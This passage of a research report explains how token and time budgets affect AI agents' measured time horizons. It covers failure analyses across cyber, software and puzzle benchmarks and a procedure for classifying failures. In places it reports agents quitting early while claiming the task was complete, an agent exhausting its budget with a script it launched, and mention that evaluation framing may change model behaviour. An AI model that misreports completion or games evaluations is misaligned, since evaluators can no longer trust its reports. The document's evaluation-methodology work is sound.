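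The fitted exponent could be too low or too high. Suppose one-hour tasks need between 0.5 and 50 million tokens, with a median of 5 million, and ten-hour tasks need ten times as much. If no run exceeds 50 million tokens, agents can solve every one-hour task but only the half of the ten-hour tasks that need the fewest tokens. The median for the solved ten-hour tasks is about 16 million. Tokens then appear to rise threefold for a tenfold increase in human time, which gives an exponent of 0.5 when the true one is 1. But many models also solve the short tasks many times, and the lowest token count among many successes will be lower than the lowest among a few. This reduces the token counts for short tasks and makes the relation look steeper than it is.

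Human times also add errors. METR explains in its January note that it leaves failed human attempts out of its estimates, partly because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. An attempt that a person gives up on is a censored observation, much like a run in which an agent runs out of tokens. If METR took a failed eight-hour attempt as evidence that the task needs more than eight hours, its task lengths would increase.

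### Human difficulty and token use on SWE-bench

Bai and colleagues found a much weaker relation between experts' time ratings and the tokens that agents used on 500 software issues from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The experts had sorted the issues by how long a developer would need: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four. Only three issues were in the last group, so Bai and colleagues merged it with the one-to-four-hour group.

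The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between difficulty rating and tokens used was 0.32. If there were no ties, the issue rated harder would have used more tokens in 66% of pairs. About 7% of the issues rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average issue rated over an hour, and 11% of those rated over an hour used fewer than the average issue rated under 15 minutes.

The narrow range of task lengths in SWE-bench makes this weaker evidence against AISI's power law. Suppose token use is proportional to human time, with individual tasks scattered by a factor of three, as in the first example. Tau is then about 0.72 if task lengths typically differ from the median by a factor of ten, but about 0.36 if they differ by a factor of two. Both figures assume lognormal distributions.

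The ratings are also rough. When Kwa and colleagues had people attempt four issues rated under 15 minutes, the issues took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two issues rated at one to four hours took between two and three hours each. Some of the difference is because the ratings assume an engineer who has spent a few hours learning the code. Still, the true gap between "quick" and "long" issues may be only about fourfold, which would make a strong correlation unlikely.

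Bai and colleagues also averaged tokens over all four runs of each model, including failures, whereas AISI used only the successful run with the fewest tokens. An average over all runs depends on how long each agent keeps trying after going wrong. Both studies can therefore be right: human time predicts the minimum number of tokens needed for success over a wide range of task lengths, but poorly predicts how many an agent will use on a particular issue.

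For an evaluator choosing a cap, the scatter matters as much as the trend. A cap at the median need for a given task length cuts off half the tasks of that length. With a scatter of a factor of three, covering 95% of them takes about six times the median. Agents' own estimates are not a reliable guide either. Bai and colleagues had models predict their token use before starting, and the predictions were systematically too low and correlated with actual use at 0.39 at best.

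### Horizons at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens

AISI normally caps its cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens. It chose such a low cap to keep models comparable and to produce enough failures to measure a horizon. Under this cap, it estimated that frontier models' 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

In July 2026, AISI compared time horizons at token budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million. At the current frontier, the 80% horizon rose from roughly 2 hours at the smaller budget to 14 hours at the larger one. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. Among models released over the past year, the fitted frontier trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

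AISI describes its method as a penalised logistic fit to token-censored success rates. In a fit of this kind, a run counts as a success at a given budget only if it succeeded within that many tokens. The evaluator fits the usual logistic curve to these outcomes, separately for each budget, and reads off the human time at which the curve passes 80%. With h as the 50% horizon and β as the steepness, that is

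h₈₀ = h · 0.25^(1/β)

If the 50% horizon h is 20 hours, the 80% horizon is 2.8 hours for β = 0.7, 5 hours for β = 1 and 10 hours for β = 2. A larger budget can change both h and β, so the 80% horizon may grow by more or less than the 50% horizon.

The penalty is needed because an ordinary logistic fit breaks down when a model passes nearly every task. If every run succeeds, the fit keeps improving as h grows, and the best estimate is infinite. The penalty lowers the fit's score as the curve's coefficients get larger, which keeps the estimate finite but makes it depend partly on the penalty's strength. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its own penalty that had affected its published horizons.

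AISI's frontier estimate of 14 hours extends the curve past all the data, since the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few of those have human completion times. AISI had earlier warned that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates become so high that it cannot calculate horizons. The rise from 40 minutes to 4 hours is more reliable because both values lie well inside the range of task lengths.

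### What budget exhaustion alone would predict

These figures allow a test of exhaustion as the only cause of failure on long tasks. The elasticity of the horizon is its percentage change for each percentage change in budget. For a sevenfold rise from a twentyfold budget, it is

log 7 / log 20 ≈ 0.65

For the single model, whose horizon rose sixfold, it is 0.60.

Suppose a task that takes a human time t needs N = c·t^γ tokens, and the agent solves every task that fits in its budget B. Setting N equal to B gives a horizon of (B/c)^(1/γ), so the elasticity of the horizon with respect to the budget is 1/γ. Scatter between tasks does not change this if it is equally wide at every length. If AISI's exponent instead describes time as a power of tokens, the elasticity is the exponent itself.

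| Assumed relation | Elasticity | Predicted frontier horizon, starting from 2 hours | Predicted horizon of the single model, starting from 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens grow as time to the power 0.7 to 1.0 | 1.0 to 1.4 | 40 to 144 hours | 13 to 48 hours |
| Time grows as tokens to the power 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 16 to 40 hours | 5 to 13 hours |
| Tokens grow as time to the power 1.7 (AISI's illustration) | 0.6 | 12 hours | 4 hours |
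| Measured by AISI | 0.65 and 0.60 | 14 hours | 4 hours |

The first row gives the most natural reading. On that reading, if agents failed only because they ran out of tokens, the gains would be far larger than AISI measured. Something else would then have to stop agents on long tasks at 50 million tokens, such as unrepaired mistakes, early stopping or steps the model cannot do. The measured gains fall slightly short of the prediction on the second reading and do not fall short on the third. The result therefore depends on an exponent that is still uncertain.

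The frontier figure is a poor guide here because the suite's longest task takes 12 hours, so it could not have measured a horizon of 40 hours. The model would have passed every task, and the penalty would have determined the estimate. The single model is a better test because the suite could have measured growth to 8 or 10 hours. Even if its horizon rose twelvefold rather than sixfold, the elasticity would be only 0.83, still below every value in the first row.

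The exhaustion account could still hold, though. AISI's exponent comes from the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, but an 80% horizon depends on how many tokens let four runs in five succeed. Bai and colleagues found that issues requiring more tokens also vary more between runs. If that is true of long tasks in general, the budget for reliable success grows faster with task length than the fewest tokens for a single success, and the predicted elasticity falls.

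The steeper trend at 50 million tokens provides a separate test that does not require knowing the exponent. If every model were limited only by tokens and followed a power law with the same exponent, a twentyfold budget would lengthen every model's horizon by the same factor. The two trend lines would then be parallel on a logarithmic scale, but they are not. Roughly converted, a trend that doubles every 4.7 months falls behind one that is 60% steeper, doubling every 2.9 months, by a factor of about 2.9 in a year. If the newest model gains sevenfold from the larger budget, a frontier model from a year before would therefore gain only about 2.4-fold.

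Running out of tokens was therefore probably not the main limit on the older models, which failed for reasons that extra tokens could not fix. Newer models can get further before they reach that limit, so the token cap now hides more of what they can do. The weak point in this argument is the 60% figure, which is based on a small number of models. AISI can measure the horizons of the newest of these least well at 50 million tokens.

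Measurements at two budgets also cannot show whether a horizon is still growing. With a constant elasticity of 0.65, a 2-hour horizon at 2.5 million tokens would be 4.9 hours at 10 million and 14 hours at 50 million. If the horizon instead grew in proportion to the budget until it stopped at 14 hours, it would be 8 hours at 10 million tokens and reach its plateau at 17.5 million. The two horizons would be the same at 2.5 and 50 million tokens, although the first would still be growing. An evaluator who also measured at 10 and 25 million tokens could tell them apart. AISI says it is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether the hardest tasks a model can reach have stopped changing as compute grows.

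Other cyber results suggest what happens between and beyond AISI's two budgets. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research measured a 50% horizon for GPT-5.3 Codex of 3.1 hours at 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours at 10 million. That is an elasticity of 0.76, somewhat higher than AISI's, over smaller budgets. At larger budgets, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% between 10 and 100 million tokens on two simulated attacks, with no plateau. The tasks and models differ too much to combine these results into a single curve, but the results make an early plateau on long cyber tasks unlikely.

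### METR's plateau on software tasks

METR's evidence suggests the opposite. Kwa and colleagues set their token limits high enough for success rates to level off, but they also say that their harnesses made relatively limited use of compute. More than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged at $143.61 an hour. Both statements can be true, because success rates that level off with a simple harness could still rise with one that uses tokens differently. Kwa and colleagues note that taking the best of several attempts had already improved scores on some of these tasks.

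METR has since plotted time horizons against tokens in its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. GPT-4o's curve flattens at roughly ten minutes, while GPT-5's passes two hours. GPT-4o would not have matched GPT-5 on hour-long tasks at any budget on the plot, so token budget does not explain the difference between the two models.

In November 2025, METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per run, the largest budget METR had used up to then. The model's 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR found that the model generally used its tokens productively, but that tokens beyond 5 million had a modest effect. It concluded that the models on its plot were unlikely to benefit from larger budgets.

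This is fairly strong evidence against exhaustion. The budget grows 6.4-fold from 5 to 32 million tokens. If tokens had been the only limit, that increase would have raised the horizon more than modestly. Even the steep relation in AISI's illustration would have tripled it, and the other relations would have raised it more.

METR derives each curve from runs with a single large token budget, and some models' scores jump at the end because the harness reminds them to submit when their tokens are nearly gone. An agent capped at 5 million tokens would have received that reminder as it approached 5 million. The curve may therefore understate what the models can do with small budgets, which would make the true gain from extra tokens even smaller than it appears on the plot.

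Other parts of the test protocol had larger effects than the last 27 million tokens. With OpenAI's own Codex harness, METR estimated a horizon of less than an hour, though on a somewhat different set of tasks. Leaving out seven tasks that METR considered faulty raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. Changes to the task suite can matter even more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, when METR revised its tasks and moved to new testing software in January 2026. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. Comparing horizons from different suites is therefore not a sound way to estimate the effect of a budget.

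AISI acknowledges that, given METR's results, its own findings may not extend to all software tasks. The type of work could explain the difference, since a hacking agent can usually test an exploit at once and try another. The models also differ, as METR's published curves end with a model from November 2025, and AISI found the largest gains in models released from that month on. The later models that McFadyen and colleagues tested were also still improving at 10 million tokens on TerminalBench, which consists largely of software work. METR's plateau may therefore have been real for the models it tested but have moved to a higher token budget in newer ones.

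METR's tasks may also have been too short to show the benefit of a large budget. Only 14 of the 170 tasks in the suite it used for Codex-Max were eight hours or longer. To find the longest horizon that suite could measure, METR constructed a composite agent that matched, on each task, whichever real agent did best on it. The composite's horizon was about 10 hours, or about 15.5 without the faulty tasks, and METR considers both figures biased upward. Even if a much larger budget had greatly helped the agent, its measured horizon could not have been far above these figures.

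The January revision raised the number of long tasks to 31, but long horizons soon became hard to measure again. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes had a confidence interval from under 3 hours to over 12. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR has timed people on only a few of the long tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. If those estimates are off by a factor of two, a measured horizon could be off by as much, and so could any estimate of how many tokens an agent needs per hour of human work.

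## What agents were doing when they failed

Success rates at two budgets show how many more runs succeed with the larger one, but not why the rest still fail. Researchers read the logs to see whether a failed run hit the cap, stopped on its own or ended with a wrong answer. How a run ended suggests why it failed but doesn't prove it, so several studies also let agents continue or gave them a second run with a larger token budget.

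### Runs that hit the cap

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on the joint exercise in which one model hit its cap in most of its failed runs. The participating government AI institutes tested two open models, E and F, on the 40 professional-level hacking tasks in Cybench and the 79 easier ones in Intercode. Each model made ten runs per task, capped at 2.5 million tokens per run.

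Model E hit the token cap in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs, compared with 19% for Model F. On Intercode, the rates were about 22% for Model E and 4% for Model F. Model E succeeded in about 10% of its Cybench runs. If every run that hit the cap had gone on to succeed, its success rate would have been 83%, but raising the cap to 5 million tokens barely changed the actual rate.

In the logs, Model E often seemed to be stuck repeating itself. In 55% of its runs, its reasoning at one step was nearly identical to its reasoning at the step before. In 29%, it made the same tool call at least three times in a row. One agent wrote that it was giving up, then wrote the same thing on the next turn because its request to quit had not worked. A run like that can continue to the cap long after the agent has stopped trying. Model F repeated itself much less and gave up in about 40% of its failed runs.

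Hitting the cap therefore does not prove that a run failed for lack of tokens. But doubling the cap is a fairly weak test. With 400 runs at each cap, the margin of error would be about 4 points if the runs were independent, so the test could have missed a gain of 2 or 3 points. Seah and colleagues also caution that more capable models might make better use of the extra tokens.

Some failures had little to do with the budget or the model. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of Model E's failed runs on Intercode and 40% of Model F's. The instructions for one task named a file that did not exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

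A larger budget helped much more in an experiment on small coding tasks. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, had an open model repair short programs. After each attempt, the model received the number of hidden tests its repair had passed. On 18 of the programs, the success rate was 63.0% when the cap covered about one attempt, 70.8% when it covered about two, and 82.4% when it covered about four.

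On a larger set of 136 programs, the model succeeded in 73.5% of runs without a cap and 53.5% with a two-attempt cap that it was not told about. All 253 failed runs under that cap had reached it. Lifting the cap added 109 successes, equivalent to about 43% of those failures. Most of Model E's failed Cybench runs also ended at their cap, but almost none of them succeeded with a larger budget.

Even the runs without a cap had a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens, and 136 of the 144 that failed reached it. The experiment therefore cannot show how many of the remaining tasks were beyond the model. A second, weaker model succeeded in 11.1% of runs without a cap and in none of the 108 capped runs, so an evaluator who tested it only with caps would have reported a ceiling of zero.

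A model can also run out of time because it reasons at length before acting. *AutoLab* (2026), the source of the research-engineering tasks that Zheng and colleagues studied, reports that one model spent most of its time on very long chains of reasoning and took fewer than ten actions before the time limit in 9 of 12 runs on one group of tasks. A longer time limit might help such a run, but so might a limit on how long the model reasons before it acts.

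### Simulating a smaller cap

Reading a budget curve off finished runs means simulating smaller caps. Seah and colleagues did this for caps from 10,000 to 5 million tokens and found that both models reached diminishing returns before 1 million. Such a simulation is accurate if the agent has no information about the cap and the harness does nothing differently as the cap approaches.

Combining runs with different caps can also distort the result. The joint exercise pooled its runs at 2.5 million and 5 million tokens, and counted runs cut off at 2.5 million as failures at 5 million. This makes the upper end of the simulated curve too flat. Comparing the two caps directly avoids this problem.

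A simulated cap can also miss work the agent has finished but not yet declared complete. *SynthDCB* (2026), a benchmark for agents that control simulated devices, compared two ways of scoring runs at ten turns. One counted only the goals in runs the agent had already declared complete. The other stopped every run at ten turns and checked whether the agent's actions so far were enough to achieve the goals. The second method gave scores 19 to 45 points higher, depending on the model.

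The most difficult problem, which METR raised, is that an agent may plan for the budget it expects. Suppose an agent with 10 million tokens spends the first 2 million reading a program before it changes anything. A simulated cap of 2 million would score it zero. If the same agent knew from the start that it had only 2 million tokens, it might go straight to the most likely fault and repair it. It might also skip its tests and hand in a broken program, so the simulated score can be too low or too high.

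*CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 50 minutes to write a program that detects a known type of software flaw. Counting only the work finished by each time, the average success rate was 7% at 10 minutes, 26% at 30 and 32% at 50. He and colleagues acknowledge that agents given a shorter deadline from the start might have done better or worse. The curve was still far from flat at the end. The last ten minutes added only 2.25 points, but they added only 25% more time, which works out to about 23 points per tenfold increase in time.

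### Does telling an agent its budget help?

If agents plan around a budget, telling them about it should change their performance. Nabi and colleagues tested this with five versions of their experiment on the 136 programs, with 544 runs per version. In the versions with a cap, the cap was enough for about two attempts.

| Cap | Sentence added to the instructions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 73.5% |
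| None | The budget | 76.5% |
| Two attempts | None | 53.5% |
| Two attempts | An unrelated sentence | 60.7% |
| Two attempts | The budget | 57.9% |

Telling agents their token budget raised success under the cap by 4.4 points compared with saying nothing. A placebo sentence of similar length, which said only that the task was part of a batch of automated program-repair evaluations, raised it by 7.2 points. Success was therefore 2.8 points lower with the budget statement than with the placebo, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from −6.2 to +0.7. A running countdown of the remaining tokens did no better than an unrelated message at each turn.

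Knowing the budget therefore helped little on these tasks. However, the experiment used only one placebo sentence, and that sentence mentioned an evaluation, which might itself have changed the model's behavior. The tasks were also short, and an agent with enough tokens for two attempts at a small repair has little to plan.

Agents may also be unable to use the information because, as Bai and colleagues found, they underestimate how much they will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded runs by five models in four settings, including software repair and managing a warehouse. They then replayed each run and asked the model at every turn how much more of its budget it would need, or whether success had become impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the estimates were too low more often than too high. On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted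 success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

The predictions were still useful for saving tokens. If the harness had stopped each run when the model first predicted that success was impossible, it would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model. The success rate would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

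A stated budget can change an agent's behavior without improving its results. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents could search for information before answering a question. When the search tool kept returning nothing useful, agents typically waited until their last action to answer, whether they were told they had eight actions or sixteen, and the larger budget didn't improve their success. Cutting the sixteen-action runs off at eight would therefore leave most of them unfinished, even though agents told they had eight actions did just as well.

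*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) compared two agents that used the same model to answer difficult web-search questions. The standard agent's accuracy stayed at 30.7% for every budget of 30 tool calls or more. An agent designed to track its budget improved from 29.8% with 3 calls to 37.4% with 200, so the standard agent's plateau was not a ceiling for the model. The second agent also had a module that checked its answers and decided whether to continue, and the gain may come from that module rather than from knowing the budget.

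### Removing the cutoff

An evaluator can test for exhaustion more directly by removing the cap from runs that hit it. *Agent in a Bottle* did this with agents that had to label millions of items, such as product listings, on a budget of 5 million tokens. The budget was far too small for the model to read every item, so the agent had to build a labeling method that used fewer tokens, such as a small program. Ten models each attempted three tasks twice.

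Of the 60 runs, 21 ended because the agent ran out of tokens. In eight of those, the agent had not delivered the required file of answers, although it could check its remaining tokens at any time. One agent reasoned that it should monitor its budget, then started a script that called the model thousands of times and soon used up the rest of its tokens.

The researchers repeated all 21 runs with the same stated budget but no cutoff, and some scores rose a lot. The table gives the average of two runs, with new runs replacing those that the budget had ended. A perfect score is 1, and guessing scores 0.5 on the detection task.

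| Model | Task | Original score | Score without the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Detecting AI-written text | 0.713 | 0.929 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | Detecting AI-written text | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | Extracting product details | 0.184 | 0.386 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | Judging search results | 0.198 | 0.272 |

Most runs still fell short of what the same model could do when it answered items one at a time. With the cutoff in place, 48 of the 60 runs scored below the 95% confidence interval for that standard, and removing it only lowered the number to 47. This count misses improvements that stop short of the standard. It also reflects the 39 runs that the agent chose to end, which removing the cutoff could not affect. In two of those, Sonnet 5 knew enough to score 0.444 by answering the items itself, but it chose a poorer method, applying a small ready-made model without training it, and scored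 0.194 and 0.113.

These were new runs, so chance could account for some of the improvement. Some runs hit a cap through bad luck, so repeating only the capped runs would probably raise the average even with the same cap. Continuing the original runs avoids this problem. *SynthDCB* replayed 83 runs that its turn limit had cut short and extended them to as many as 50 turns. Compared with stopping at 20 turns, this raised success by 0.13 points for each GPT model, 3.1 for DeepSeek and 14.7 for Gemini. The limit therefore constrained Gemini but had almost no effect on the GPT models.

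### Runs that stop by choice

When agents stop with budget left, the timing often has little to do with whether they could still improve. Zheng and colleagues found that agents tend to stop just after submitting work, even when it is no better than what they had before. On the research-engineering tasks, the last submission before a stop was a new best only 26% of the time, compared with 47% for the same runs' other submissions. About 87% of the agents that stopped said they had completed the task, and only 3% mentioned the time.

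The pattern was similar on FrontierSWE, a set of software tasks with a 20-hour limit, where 77% of runs ended early. Other runs of the same model that had reached a similar score but kept working gained another 7.2 points out of 100. Starting a new run whenever an agent quit, and keeping the best result, would have added 3.5 points within the same time limit.

Early stopping can also make a model look unable to handle long work. *SkillHorizon* (2026) gave agents office tasks of increasing size. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 78.6% of tasks at one size but 8.1% when they were about sixteen times as large. As tasks grew, it more often stopped with little done and much of its allowance unused. On one large task, GPT-5.6 Sol finished 11 of 81 pages and stopped after 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool calls. On a separate set of 50 tasks, the same model succeeded 18% of the time in one harness and 84%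 in another. The lower score was clearly not the model's limit, though the harnesses may differ in more than how they handle stopping.

Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, measured what happens when a harness prevents agents from stopping. They tested two open models on 41 security tasks, with up to 2,000 turns per run, and scored each run by how many of 16 milestones it reached. Under the original rules, 96.7% of one model's runs and 92.7% of the other's ended because the agent stopped.

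In a second set of runs, the harness sent a message asking the agent to continue every time it stopped, and compacted the history when it grew too long. The mean score rose from 3.07 to 4.90 for DeepSeek and from 3.02 to 5.39 for MiMo. DeepSeek's gain was about twice as large on tasks that a stronger model had fully solved as on the rest.

Most of the benefit of continuing came early. DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 milestones between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. Over the same period, the share of turns on which it tried to stop rose from 1% to 42%. The later plateau therefore reflects a lack of attempts as well as of progress. Continuing also raised the average cost of a DeepSeek run on the 21 easier tasks from $0.21 to $3.36.

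Agents' own judgments were unreliable here too. They were sometimes too pessimistic, whereas the models in Lin and colleagues' tests were usually too optimistic about failing runs. After an agent's summary called a milestone impossible, the agent still reached it in 10.6% of cases for DeepSeek and 13.7% for MiMo. Runs without such a judgment reached the same milestones about twice as often. The judgment may have discouraged the agent, or it may have been more common in runs already going badly.

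Preventing an agent from stopping early does not always help, however. *Back to Basics* (2026) trained a web agent on short exercises and found that it ended longer tasks too soon. The researchers then removed the final "done" step from its training. The agent used its whole budget of 40 actions in 96% of runs, but its success rate went from 39.2% to 34.4% on one set of tasks and from 20.3% to 22.5% on another. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance. The agent had not learned to combine short exercises into a complete task, and working longer did not make up for that.

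### Scoring unfinished work

When a run ends before the agent has finished, the evaluator's scoring method can affect whether the budget looks too small. Suppose a task has ten equal parts and an agent completes one part per million tokens. Under pass-or-fail scoring, the agent scores zero at 1, 2, 4 and 8 million tokens, which looks like a capability ceiling. If each part earns credit, it scores 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, and the evaluator can see that the agent needs a slightly larger budget.

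*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of partial credit to score 17 models on 46 long command-line tasks, with a 90-minute limit. Only 6.4% of the 782 runs passed by scoring at least 0.95 out of 1. Another 62.8% made some progress, and 30.8% made almost none. Ninety runs scored between 0.75 and 0.95, more than the 50 that passed.

An agent with a high partial score might still fail with more time, because the last check may test the one part of the task that the model cannot do. Partial credit is better evidence that the agent ran out of budget if the score was still rising when the run ended.

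Other benchmarks grade whatever the agent has produced when the run stops. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that 11.8% of graded TerminalBench runs that hit the time limit still passed. The agent had finished the work in those runs but had not ended them, so counting every timeout as a failure would have missed these successes. He et al. require a run to end normally before it can pass. When they dropped that rule and their rules about the quality of the agent's process, one model's success rate rose from 39.7% to 48.7%.

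*Agent in a Bottle* fills in missing answers with uninformative ones, so an agent that submits no answers on the detection task scores 0.5, the same as one that guesses. GPT 5.6 Sol's original average on this task was exactly 0.500, which does not measure how well it could detect AI-written text.

Agents can also finish the work and then report it incorrectly. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests long sequences of software requests, examined 219 failed runs on its longest tasks, excluding tasks with suspected faults. In 169 of them, the agent had made every required change correctly and failed only the check on its final answer. Nearly all of these came from two of the benchmark's simulated settings, so the pattern may reflect those tasks more than agents in general. Still, a larger budget would be unlikely to fix a missing field in an otherwise correct result.

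Evaluators also leave some failures out. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, excluded 220 of 746 failed runs from its analysis. In 141 of them, the system had crashed before the agent took its first step, and in the other 79, the log was too unclear to determine why the run failed. *Benchmarks as Software* excluded about 27% of all runs because of infrastructure errors. Excluding such errors is reasonable if they occur at random, but if they are more common in long runs, it removes the runs most likely to show whether extra budget helps.

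### How to classify a failure

The studies above suggest the following procedure for a task that an agent has failed.

1. **Check the test first.** Look for crashes, missing files, misleading instructions and graders that reject correct work. Set these failures aside and report how many there were.

2. **Record how the run ended and grade what it left.** Note whether the agent hit a cap, stopped or submitted an answer, and whether its score was still rising. If the work is already correct, the problem lies in the final report or the stopping rule.

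3. **If the run hit the cap, continue it from its saved state.** Use a much larger budget, such as ten times the original, because doubling may be too little to show an effect. Give the same number of extra tokens to new runs at the old cap. If the continued runs succeed much more often than the new ones, budget exhaustion is the likely cause.

4. **If the agent stopped by itself, ask it to continue.** Send the same neutral message to every agent that stops, including those that have succeeded. Otherwise the message tells the agent that its answer was wrong. If the agent then succeeds, the original failure was due to early stopping.

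5. **If the agent submitted a wrong answer, start several new runs.** A mixture of successes and failures suggests that the agent can do the task but sometimes makes a mistake it does not repair. The log may show where the mistake occurred.

6. **If every attempt fails, report the limits of the search.** State the largest budget, the number of runs and the test protocol. Ten failures out of ten are still consistent with a success rate as high as 26%, so "unsolved in ten runs of 50 million tokens" is more accurate than "impossible."

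## Experiments that lengthen a task without making its steps harder

Failure logs cannot fully separate the length of a task from its difficulty, because long tasks in ordinary benchmarks differ from short ones in many ways. An eight-hour programming task has more steps than a half-hour one, but it usually also involves more code and a less familiar problem. Suppose an agent completes 80% of 10-step tasks, which implies a fatal mistake on about 2.2% of steps. At the same error rate, it would complete 41% of 40-step tasks. If it completed only 20%, the steps must have become harder, with a fatal mistake on about 3.9% of them. Nobody can do this calculation on an ordinary benchmark, because the number of steps in each task is unknown.

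Researchers build tasks whose length they can set. Some use puzzles that require applying the same rule repeatedly, and others join short tasks that the model can already do. In most of these experiments, the model writes a single response without tools, so the relevant budget is the number of tokens in that response.

### Four puzzles and a collapse in accuracy

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles. These models write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

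| Puzzle | Goal | Shortest solution at size n |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 crossings for n = 3 |
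| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a given stack | Grows roughly in proportion to n |

The experiments mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with versions of the same models that do not reason first. Each response could use up to 64,000 tokens, and each model gave 25 responses at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole response a failure.

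On small puzzles, the ordinary versions matched or beat the reasoning models with fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but accuracy fell to zero for both on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. More samples did not help on the hardest puzzles. Including a solution algorithm in the prompt did not help on the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping either.

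The number of reasoning tokens rose with the size of the puzzle at first, then unexpectedly fell as accuracy approached zero, although most responses were far below the 64,000-token limit. The fall was largest for OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on how reasoning models use extra computation.

### The reply about output limits

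*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), a widely shared reply, argued that the experiment had measured the length of the answers instead of the models' reasoning. Its main objections were that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long for the token limit, that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution, and that the automatic grading could not tell a model that was unable to solve a puzzle from one that declined to write out every move. The author listed as "C. Opus" was Anthropic's Claude Opus model.

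Arithmetic can test the first objection. At an assumed 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 6,400 moves. Twelve disks need 4,095 moves and thirteen need 8,191, so thirteen is the smallest number of disks whose solution exceeds the limit. The last column gives the reply's estimate, 5(2ⁿ − 1)² tokens.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens at 10 per move | Share of 64,000 | Tokens by the reply's formula |
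|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% | 4,805 |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% | 80,645 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% | 325,125 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% | 5.2 million |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% | 84 million |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% | 335 million |

Accuracy therefore collapsed when the answer needed only 2% to 4% of the 64,000-token limit. The models also had to fit their reasoning within that limit, and the prompt asked them to write a complete list of moves for every solution they considered. But at eight disks, the limit could hold 25 such lists.

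The reply's formula gives a much lower limit because it assumes that the model rewrites the whole sequence at every move, which the prompt did not ask for. If the formula were right, no model could have solved eight disks within 64,000 tokens, yet DeepSeek-R1 did so 18.2% of the time. The reply also misapplies its own formula, which allows six disks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, not the "7–8" it reports. The Decoder reports that Lawsen later said the reply was a joke and full of errors.

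Where the first mistake occurs is further evidence against a token shortage. With ten disks, models typically made their first illegal move within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves. Shojaee and colleagues added this analysis in a later version of their paper, which also omits puzzles with more than twelve disks.

Opus and Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that solves the fifteen-disk puzzle, instead of listing all 32,767 moves. They report very high accuracy with fewer than 5,000 tokens, though from too few trials to give a reliable rate. The models evidently knew the procedure, but the program doesn't show whether they could carry it out by hand. The program is enough for someone who wants the puzzle solved, but Shojaee and colleagues excluded such tools because they wanted to test whether models can follow a long chain of steps themselves.

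The falling number of reasoning tokens is harder to interpret. The Decoder quotes Lawrence Chan of METR, who considers it good judgment, because a model that expects to make mistakes over thousands of moves has reason to look for an alternative. If he is right, the model stopped early with budget left, as many agents do. A higher token limit would not have changed the result, but nobody forced the models to continue, so the fall does not show that more reasoning would have been useless.

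### Puzzles without a solution

The objection about River Crossing was correct. Shojaee and colleagues had used a boat with three seats for all puzzles with four or more pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which repeated the experiment on solvable puzzles only, explains that a boat with two seats can take at most three pairs across, and a boat with three seats at most five. A boat with four or more seats can take any number. The puzzles with six or more pairs were therefore impossible, and failing them did not show a weakness in the model. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped them.

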